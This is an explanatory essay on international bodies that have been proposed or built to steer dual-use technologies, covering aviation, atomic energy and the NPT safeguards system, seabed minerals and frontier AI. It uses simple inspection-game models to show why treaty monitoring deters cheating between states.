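# Global institutions for steering powerful technologies toward beneficial uses

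## What it means to steer a technology, and why countries would do it together

Since 1919, diplomats, scientists and campaigners have proposed international bodies to keep powerful technologies from harmful uses and direct them toward good ones. The earliest proposals covered aircraft. Later ones covered atomic energy, the minerals of the deep seabed, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chemical weapons and biology. Since about 2018, most new proposals have concerned artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals led to working organisations with budgets and inspectors, but others remained drafts.

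Steering technology means influencing which technologies people develop, in what order, for which uses and for whose benefit. Solar panels are an example. Their backers intended them as a substitute for fossil fuels and kept paying for improvements while the panels were far too expensive to compete. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Sandberg puts the fall in price per module at 20% for every doubling of the total shipped. Higher energy prices and taxes have also moved inventors toward cleaner technology, according to the literature review in *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper on AI and renewable energy. The review also describes how infrastructure, regulation, skills and sunk investment hold the carbon-based energy system in place.

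A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, often with the same equipment. An aircraft, for example, can carry passengers or bombs. Preventing bombings while allowing passenger flights requires governing how people use aircraft, which is much harder than banning a machine with only one use.

An international regime is the set of rules, organisations and habits by which states jointly govern one matter. For example, a letter posted in Kenya reaches a house in Norway because the postal services of both countries follow common rules. Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982) supplied the standard definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge. In Krasner's account, governments in a regime, unlike those in a one-off agreement, will give up a short-term advantage because they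 expect others to do the same later. He also distinguished breaking a regime's rules in secret from openly rejecting its principles. Spies who pose as diplomats weaken the regime that protects embassies but hide what they do, so they leave its principle unchallenged, whereas the groups that seized American diplomats with the Iranian government's approval attacked the principle itself.

### Four things an international body can do

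An international body can forbid or limit harmful uses, set standards, develop the technology jointly, or share its gains. Scholars often use more categories. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions, and the literature review *International AI Institutions* has seven models. Many of the additional categories cover supporting work, such as assembling the scientific evidence (as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does) or monitoring whether members comply.

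Governments can prohibit a technology early. The United Nations issued a protocol against blinding laser weapons in October 1995, and it took effect in July 1998, before any army had used such a weapon in battle. Governments have largely supported it, though some have since developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly get around it. Sandberg reviewed many bans, from margarine to human cloning, and found that they tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can build the technology cheaply and secretly. None of the bans he reviewed worked completely.

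The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel, and Ho and colleagues use it as a precedent for a similar AI body. They see both safety and commercial reasons for common standards. Companies may refuse to export AI to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable, so common standards could spread the technology faster. They worry, though, that AI may change faster than a standards body can write standards for it.

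The usual precedent for joint development is CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose member states pool money for machines. Ho and colleagues sketch a similar AI Safety Project with shared computers and researchers, but warn that it might pull safety specialists out of the companies that build the most capable systems.

Gavi, a public-private partnership that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, is one example of sharing a technology's gains. Some people defend sharing as a matter of justice. It also gives governments a reason to comply with an institution's rules, because they could lose what they receive if they cheat. Planners of atomic energy control made this bargain explicit by offering help with peaceful uses in exchange for inspection. Dual use is again a problem, because sharing a system for beneficial purposes may also give recipients the means to cause harm.

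Existing bodies mostly do one of these things well, and writers on AI choose precedents to match the task they have in mind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, finds that nuclear models dominate discussions of safety standards, monitoring and verification (checking, by inspection or technical means, that a party keeps an agreement). Several proposals combine features of ICAO, CERN and the nuclear agency, while other scholars expect only a patchwork of overlapping bodies. According to *International AI Institutions*, the alternatives to founding a new organisation are for a powerful state to regulate at home and let the effects spread through trade, or for governments to apply existing international law or adapt an organisation they already have. States have lately leaned toward extending and adapting what exists, which should moderate expectations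 for large new agencies.

### Why national rules may fall short

A government can license every laboratory and software company on its territory and still suffer from an accident or attack that began in another country. Ho and colleagues add that AI products also come in from abroad, so national regulation may fail even inside the country that passes it.

The problem grows with the number of actors, even well-meaning ones. Suppose twenty laboratories in twenty countries are each considering whether to release a new organism that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Sandberg discusses this effect as the "unilateralist's curse" and concludes that the actors need to coordinate, or at least pool what they know.

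Rivalry is the other reason. Opponents of AI regulation already argue that it would cost their country its lead, and Ho and colleagues expect the pressure to grow as AI improves. A small example shows how this can trap two governments that would both prefer restraint. Each chooses whether to restrain a dangerous technology or to race for it, and the numbers stand for how good the result is for each (A's result first):

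| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by restraining. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Krasner treats as the classic case in which an international regime can make a difference.

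Now add inspectors. They catch a cheat with probability p. A cheat that they catch pays a penalty L and also loses a benefit b that the agreement had been providing, such as access to the technology for peaceful uses. Cheating on a partner that restrains itself is now worth 4 − p(L + b) on average, against 3 for keeping the agreement. Cheating stops paying when

p(L + b) > 1.

With a penalty of 4 and no benefit at stake, inspectors need to catch more than one cheat in four (p above 0.25). Adding a benefit of 1 lowers that threshold to one in five (0.20). Better inspection, harsher penalties and larger benefits can therefore substitute for one another, at least in theory.

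Mathematicians call such problems inspection games. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector with limited resources and another party that has a reason to break its obligations. The applications range from arms control to tax audits and fare evasion. A tram company, for example, can't check every passenger, so it relies on some checks and a fine.

Inspection can also reduce the reward for racing alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building checks into AI chips, argues that verification would probably stabilise an AI agreement by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead. If early discovery cuts the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3.5, the condition becomes p(L + b) > 0.5, and the detection rate needed in the last example falls to one in ten.

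Monitoring has limits as a deterrent, partly because inspectors need time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that restrain AI. In the model, the chance of catching a secret advance is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the intensity of monitoring and w is the window for catching the advance. If the window is halved, monitoring must be twice as intense to keep the same chance of detection. In the paper's worked example, a detection chance of about 32% is enough to deter cheating, but only if a government makes the same calculation. A government that cheated anyway would go undetected about 68% of the time.

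Monitoring also burdens the countries that accept it. In the table above, each side gains 2 more from cooperation than from a race, so a government would refuse any inspection system whose burden on it exceeded 2. Even a good agreement doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because in the same model mutual racing remains a stable result after both countries accept the monitoring. In the small example, if the penalty is simply the partner's retaliation, a partner that is already racing has little left to threaten, and racing still beats restraint by 1 to 0.

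The payoffs are open to dispute. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks), argues that the race is so dangerous that a government would prefer mutual restraint even to winning. If the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, a government does best to restrain itself when its rival does. It should then choose restraint if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the payoff for mutual racing also falls from 1 to 0.25, that threshold drops to 20%. On this view, verification can be far from perfect, because it only has to raise each government's confidence in its rival's restraint above the threshold.

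In the opposite case, each government cares only about its lead over the other. Mutual restraint and mutual racing then both score zero, so an agreement offers them nothing. Krasner saw no role for regimes in purely zero-sum rivalry, and he reported the political economist Susan Strange's harsher view that regimes collapse whenever bargaining power or perceived national interest shifts. The prospects for cooperation therefore depend heavily on what leaders believe winning would bring them, which inspectors can't determine.

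### Acting early, with little knowledge

Even governments that trust one another have to decide when to act. In 1980 the British technology scholar David Collingridge described why this is difficult, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, the technology is entrenched and, in his words, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

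He used electricity planning as an example of how entrenchment happens. To be safe, planners forecast high growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast comes true, and small-scale generation or energy saving looks like the riskier choice.

Collingridge recommended choices that people can reverse cheaply, which means keeping several options alive at once, building many small units instead of a few giant ones, and keeping fixed costs low. He didn't think better forecasting would solve his dilemma. His approach gives up the economies of scale that large systems bring. He also saw that competition between companies or countries makes the dilemma worse, because everyone tries to go faster down the same path and the options narrow. Genus and Stirling point out that he didn't explain how to determine who counts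 as affected by a technology, or how those people would get any influence over powerful interests, a gap that an institution would have to fill.

Differential technological development is a way to act on partial knowledge. It means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) divides protective technologies into safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes. Safety technologies modify the dangerous thing itself, like locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Defensive technologies reduce the harm it does, like seat belts and airbags, which leave the basic car unchanged. Substitutes, such as clean energy, replace the risky technology. Cryptographers are doing something similar now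 by developing encryption that could withstand quantum computers before anyone has built one able to break today's codes.

The approach still requires someone to judge which technologies are protective and which are dangerous, and people get this wrong. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed it would make war impossible. Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and American engineers translated it and used it for stealth aircraft. Sandberg concedes that general-purpose technologies are especially hard to judge, though he thinks people disagree less about what makes a technology safer than about whether it is good.

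One willing government or foundation can pay for a protective technology, such as a vaccine or a better lock, without the others' agreement. Slowing a dangerous technology requires nearly everyone to cooperate, since a single holdout can develop it. The case for an international body is therefore much stronger for slowing dangerous technologies than for speeding up protective ones.

### Frontier AI and the two questions

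Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute means both the specialised chips that developers use to train and run them and the amount of calculation involved. Compute interests would-be regulators because it is physical. *The Manhattan Trap* relies on this point: under current methods, a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which other states could easily observe. That meets Sandberg's conditions for a ban that works, but it may not continue to do so. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in four years. Controls on the largest projects could therefore gain time without keeping any particular capability scarce permanently.

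Every body of this kind since 1919 has raised the question of whether power should lie with rulers or the ruled, workers or owners of capital, rich or poor states. People who favour steering disagree about its purpose. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, judge an innovation by what it does for workers. A working group of the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), in its outline *Steering technological change*, puts the public good ahead of profit and worries about large corporations, especially those in the Global North, gathering power at the expense of poorer countries.

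The other question is whether governments can agree on such a body, check compliance and enforce the rules. The benefit b in the formula connects this question to the politics of who holds power. Governments without the technology will want b to be large before they let inspectors in, while those who own the technology have a strong incentive to keep it small.

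## Aviation and atomic energy, 1919 to the 1970s

### Airliners and bombers

In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force, but German companies soon built airliners. Airliners of the time could carry bombs after fairly minor changes, so a general ban on bombers would have favoured whichever country had the biggest airline. A separate 1919 convention on air travel, agreed in Paris, did little about this. It gave each state sovereignty over its own airspace and set up a commission to agree technical rules, such as those for pilots' licences.

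When a disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, the French government proposed putting civil aviation under international control and giving the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, the use of heavy bombers. Some campaigners wanted an international organisation that would own aircraft outright, as the historian Waqar Zaidi describes in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021). Its airlines would bind countries together through trade, and its air force would act against aggressors. In the most radical versions of these plans, governments would hand their existing airlines and air forces to the League.

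The conference agreed to none of this. Germany had a large airline and no lawful air force, so international control would have taken away the only aviation it could openly have. The United States had never joined the League and wouldn't put its airlines under such a body. A British draft of March 1933 would have abolished military aircraft if states found a way to supervise civil ones, but it still allowed bombing as a police measure in remote regions, which in practice meant the colonies. Germany walked out in October 1933, and a European air agreement made little sense without it.

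Fear of bombing was only part of the reason people wanted international control of aviation, and people in both Britain and the United States favoured the amount of control that suited their own country. Zaidi argues that the British proposals also reflected national enthusiasm for flying and Britain's strength in aviation and science. During the Second World War, British supporters wanted a powerful international organisation partly to protect their airlines from American ones. Most American internationalists, Zaidi finds, agreed with their government and aviation industry that air travel needed very little international regulation.

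Fifty-two governments signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in December 1944. Australia and New Zealand had proposed a world body that would own and operate the main international airlines, and Britain wanted an authority to allocate routes. The United States had most of the world's transport aircraft and wanted open competition. None of these positions won enough support, so countries negotiated routes and fares in pairs, and the new International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) took on the technical work.

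ICAO's governing Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A government can depart from a standard but must notify ICAO of the difference. Other governments have to recognise its pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if these meet the minimum standards. Since 1999 ICAO has also run mandatory audits of governments, which check whether each country has adequate aviation laws and enough qualified inspectors. ICAO can't ground airlines itself, but national authorities can. The American regulator, for example, stops airlines from adding flights to the United States if it finds that their country doesn't meet ICAO standards.

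In the inspection formula, ICAO has a high chance of detecting offenders and a large benefit at stake, because few countries want to lose international flights. These advantages make it a weak precedent for controlling weapons. A country with careless regulators mostly endangers its own passengers and gains little by cheating. The Chicago Convention forbids governments to misuse civil aviation, but no inspectors check whether they comply. The 1932 problem of airliners being converted into bombers had also become less urgent by 1944, since purpose-built bombers far outperformed them.

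### An authority that would own the mines

Zaidi writes that internationalists turned from aircraft to atomic energy after August 1945. Its peaceful and military uses were much harder to separate than those of aircraft. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to make fuel for power stations, and can raise it further to make material for bombs. Reactors also turn some of the remaining uranium into plutonium, which can be used in bombs too.

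*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the American proposals from 1944 to 1946. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, suggested moving in stages from sharing basic research to inspections and finally to converting the bombs to peaceful uses. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The State Department then formed a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company. The committee asked a group of consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, for a detailed plan.

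*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) argued that inspection alone couldn't work because of national rivalry. If every country could lawfully run enrichment plants, each would compete to have the best, and inspectors would have to work out whether a lawful plant served an unlawful purpose. The report proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority carry out all "dangerous" activities, and that countries and companies be barred from them. This would make an inspector's job much easier, since any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

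The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 classed three kinds of activity as dangerous: supplying uranium and thorium, producing bomb-grade material in quantity, and making weapons from it. Its proposed Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of the two metals and keep surveying for new ones. The report classed the medical use of radioactive isotopes, small research reactors, and power stations that ran on specially treated fuel as safe activities, which countries and companies could carry out under licence.

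The consultants had considered a monopoly over everything to do with atomic energy, but rejected it because it would disrupt so many industrial and economic practices that agreement might become impossible. In its covering letter to the report, officially titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Acheson's committee liked the freedom this decision left for research. It saw little hope in an agreement that merely "outlawed" atomic weapons.

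The boundary between safe and dangerous depended on "denaturing", which meant mixing in another isotope to spoil the fuel for bombs but not for reactors. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this isn't technically possible in the way people then believed. The consultants warned that a country with large plants and good engineers could reverse denaturing, and that new bomb designs might make some safe material dangerous. They therefore wanted the Authority to keep reconsidering the boundary and to do the advanced research needed to set it.

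The Authority would also spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would have a decisive lead if the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory. The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages, and its bombs last. The consultants conceded that this would end the American monopoly sooner, but they thought it would end anyway. They set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

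### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he changed it substantially. He presented the result, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a plan of his own. The three plans, as Zaidi and Dafoe describe them, differed most on these points:

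| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | The Authority owns or leases the mines | Mostly private industry, under licence and inspection | Countries keep their mines |
| Punishment | Left open | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left open | No veto on atomic matters | Veto stays |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up last | The United States gives them up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | All countries destroy their bombs within three months |

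Baruch attacked the veto, which allows any of five great powers to block the Security Council, because he thought time would be short. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from the Australian minister Evatt, records the argument. Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch. Once the Authority had plants around the world, however, a government that seized one might need only about a year, and a veto would protect it while it built the bomb.

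Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported a warm reception for the speech, followed by private complaints among delegates that the veto clause was "unrealistic". Several American critics thought the veto did not matter. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without the Security Council's permission. Gromyko's plan had a more obvious weakness, since it made each government responsible for punishing its own violations. It also required the United States to disarm almost at once, which no American government would have accepted.

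In December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report that followed the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so its abstention amounted to rejection. The talks dragged on, and the United Nations dissolved the Commission in 1952.

### Why the atomic plans failed

Some people blame Baruch for the Soviet rejection of his plan. It began with a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities, while the Americans would reveal nothing comparable at that stage. Wallace complained that this asked the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its research progress and its uranium, before the United States decided whether to keep playing. One of the works covered in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* concludes that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to make American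 dominance permanent.

Baruch probably reduced the chance of agreement, but a better envoy would likely have failed too. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, objected that the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process, which was equally true of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

It's also possible that Stalin never wanted an agreement. He committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions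 than American ones. Stalin never received a fairer offer, so his refusal doesn't show how he would have responded to one.

American leaders weren't very committed either. By mid-1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. Many officials expected their monopoly to last for years, partly because General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and couldn't use its poor ore quickly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In terms of the two-government table in the previous section, the Americans overestimated the gain from racing.

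The most convincing explanation for the failure to reach a deal is that inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. The Soviet Union had reason to worry about this, because several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, argued during the American nuclear monopoly for using force to stop the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have told the United States enough without seeming an existential threat to the Soviet Union. This obstacle would have remained even if the negotiators had been different and both governments had sincerely wanted a deal.

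Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes and that clearer policymaking wouldn't have prevented it. They think preventing it would have taken a much more drastic change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 and more accommodating successors, or rough military equality between the two powers. They acknowledge that this conclusion is hard to test against a single case.

### Atoms for Peace and the double task

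In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan to the United Nations, called Atoms for Peace. Governments with nuclear material would donate some of it to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The donations would leave them less material for bombs. The plan could also start without inspections across the Soviet Union, the requirement that had defeated Baruch's proposal.

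The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, but its uranium bank never became important. Countries with nuclear technology preferred to deal directly with their customers, and the United States supplied research reactors and training under dozens of separate agreements. The agency still carries out two tasks from its founding statute, promoting the peaceful use of atomic energy and checking that its help isn't used for military purposes.

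Critics see a conflict of interest, since an agency that promotes nuclear technology has a reason to overlook problems in the countries it helps. But the promotional work is the benefit b in the inspection formula, and it's probably why so many countries without the technology accepted inspections.

Under the statute, inspectors report violations to the Director General, who reports them to the Board of Governors, a body of about three dozen countries. The Board calls on the offending country to remedy the violation and reports it to the Security Council and General Assembly. It can also cut off the Agency's help and ask for the return of materials. The Security Council and individual governments decide on any tougher measures.

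### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It separates the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) from all others, which promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

Under Article III they also accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material, including what they produce themselves. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits countries that can share equipment, materials and information to do so. Under Article VI, all parties agree to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

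The obligations aren't equally enforceable. Article III comes with inspectors and a procedure for violations. Article IV doesn't specify how much help anyone must give. Article VI has no deadline, and no agency checks whether the five are trying. States without nuclear weapons have complained about this ever since, and some writers on AI expect an arrangement among a few advanced countries to attract the same criticism.

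The inequality also helps explain why the great powers agreed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports an argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. The Baruch Plan would have required the United States to give up its weapons and the Soviet Union to open its territory. The NPT required little of either. Nearly every country eventually joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and any member can leave with three months' notice.

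### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's accounting and inspection of nuclear material. A government first declares its nuclear material and facilities. It also gives the IAEA the design of each plant, so that inspectors can identify where someone might divert material and choose where to measure. The plant then records all nuclear material that enters and leaves, and the government reports the totals to the IAEA.

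Inspectors visit to compare the records with what is there. They count items, weigh containers and take samples for laboratories. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved material. At intervals the plant takes a full physical inventory, and the inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 420 kg. It should have 80 kg left. If the inspectors find 78 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. This may be a measurement error or material stuck in the pipes, or someone may have taken it. The IAEA judges the gap partly against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses along the way:

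| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

These numbers are rough, and some experts consider them too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The IAEA also aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a set time, which depends on the material. The target is about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because a skilled team could turn them into a weapon within weeks. For low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing, it is a year.

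Accounting works less well in big plants. A factory that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore rely heavily on seals and cameras there. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had similar doubts about whether inspectors could police such plants in national hands, so they wanted an international body to own them.

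### The record

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use this assistance only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. It had never joined the NPT, and the reactor wasn't under IAEA inspection, so the Agency had no violation to report. The exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees conditions for nuclear sales. Many poorer countries saw the group as a cartel that went back on Article IV of the NPT.

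Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found a large secret enrichment programme, some of it at a site the IAEA had been visiting. Before the war, inspectors had mostly checked whether Iraq's declaration was accurate and had little power to find out whether it was complete. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and short-notice access to places a government hasn't declared.

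The IAEA was already more suspicious when North Korea made its first declaration in 1992. North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Laboratory analysis of samples suggested it had done so several times, so the IAEA asked to inspect two waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its reactors in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the cheating thirteen years before the test, but no government found a penalty or an offer that stopped North Korea.

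South Africa built six bombs in secret, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991. President de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993. The inspectors then worked through years of records from the enrichment plant to check whether the declared uranium matched what the plant could have produced. They concluded that it matched, which shows that a country can disarm and prove it fairly convincingly. But the government had already decided to disarm and wanted people to believe it, which made the inspectors' work far easier than in Iraq or North Korea.

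Iran is the current test of the safeguards system. In June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. That September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on terms for resuming inspections, but Iran took no steps to carry them out before it ended the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A second war began in February 2026. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

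The Bushehr power plant is the only site in Iran that inspectors have visited since February. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that the IAEA couldn't verify the location or state of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This material contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect a loss within about one month, but it last verified this material almost eighteen months ago. It says it can't rule out that Iran has diverted some declared material, though *Iran* (Libnanews, 2026) points out that this isn't evidence of diversion.

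The Western governments and Iran disagree about who must act first. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States insist that a country can't suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances, and they cite the IAEA's view that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that Iran, Russia and China say full inspections depend on an end to attacks and threats. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief said at the end of November that the IAEA couldn't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes. Iran also accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as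 cover. The Soviet Union had a similar fear in 1946, and the strikes will make it harder to persuade other governments that admitting inspectors is safe.

Baruch's argument about the veto is also relevant again. Russia and China can veto new Security Council action against Iran. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran anticipated this, so they arranged for old UN sanctions to return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could then only help the side that wanted sanctions. The sanctions returned in September 2025, but they haven't brought the inspectors back, and Iran disputes their legitimacy.

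### Is the nuclear comparison useful for AI?

Much of the recent interest in this history comes from people who write about AI, some of whom want an IAEA-style agency for it. Zaidi and Dafoe support studying the comparison but list many reasons for caution. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI. Atomic energy had little proven economic value in the 1940s, but AI already has many commercial uses. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb does, whereas the risks of AI accidents are more theoretical. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more nuclear weapons, while AI has no obvious point where further progress stops giving an advantage.

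Some of these differences may shrink. Zaidi and Dafoe described AI research in 2021 as relatively open, but the leading companies have since kept much more about their best systems to themselves. Other differences are likely to last. Compute is the closest thing AI has to uranium, but according to one of the works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, chips aren't radioactive and are harder to detect. A thief can also copy a stolen AI system endlessly, which isn't possible with stolen plutonium.

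The review argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even if the two aren't alike. It says nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, examples of failed plans to avoid, and precedents that make ambitious proposals seem less outlandish. For example, Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project leads one researcher, Toby Ord, to doubt that an AI project could keep its lead secret long enough to do its safety work at the end. This is a fair defence of reading the history, but it's less helpful for deciding whether a particular policy would work. If both similarities and differences count as lessons, no evidence could show that the comparison is wrong.

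Each lesson seems better judged by what it depends on. The significant quantity depends on physics. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs has changed little since 1945, so inspectors can use the same threshold for decades. The compute needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling, so a threshold for AI would need constant revision, and older hardware would become dangerous over time. The consultants of 1946 had a mild version of this problem with denatured fuel.

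The conflict between inspection and security depends on rivalry, so it should carry over to AI much better. Two governments that each fear an attack on their data centres have the same reason to hide them as Stalin had to hide his reactors. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* is more pessimistic, finding no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The NPT isn't a counterexample, because the five nuclear powers kept their weapons.

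## The deep seabed and the transfer of technology, 1967 to 1994

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the countries that owned nuclear technology decide how much of it to share. By the time it opened for signature in 1968, dozens of former colonies had joined the United Nations, where each had one vote in the General Assembly. Over the next 25 years they used those votes to try to make sharing a legal duty, first for seabed minerals and then for industrial technology in general.

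### Pardo's speech

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, the ambassador of newly independent Malta, told a General Assembly committee about manganese nodules. These potato-sized lumps lie on the ocean floor several kilometres down and contain nickel, copper and cobalt as well as manganese. Pardo took his figures from a 1965 book by John Mero. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), Mero estimated that the Pacific nodules held enough nickel for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 100 years for known reserves on land. He thought a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and extract metal worth $40 to $100.

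Under a 1958 convention, a coastal state could claim the seabed off its shore as far out as anyone could exploit it, so claims could extend farther as technology improved. Pardo predicted a scramble bigger than the colonial division of Africa and Asia, in which "the strong would get stronger, the rich richer". He also warned that cheap metal from the seabed would hurt countries that depended on exporting metal mined on land.

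Elisabeth Mann Borgese's introduction to Pardo's *The Common Heritage* (1975) describes his proposal that the United Nations declare the seabed beyond national limits the common heritage of mankind, and that a treaty create an agency to run it as a trustee for all countries. Common heritage meant that nobody could own the seabed, an international body would manage it for peaceful uses and for later generations, and all countries would share the benefits. Pardo avoided the word "property" because the Roman idea of property included a right to misuse.

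He was acting when, in Collingridge's account, a technology is easy to control but little is known about its effects. He quoted an American congressman who had asked why there was any rush, since nobody could mine the deep seabed yet. The congressman was right that mining was not yet possible, but waiting would have let national claims decide who controlled the seabed.

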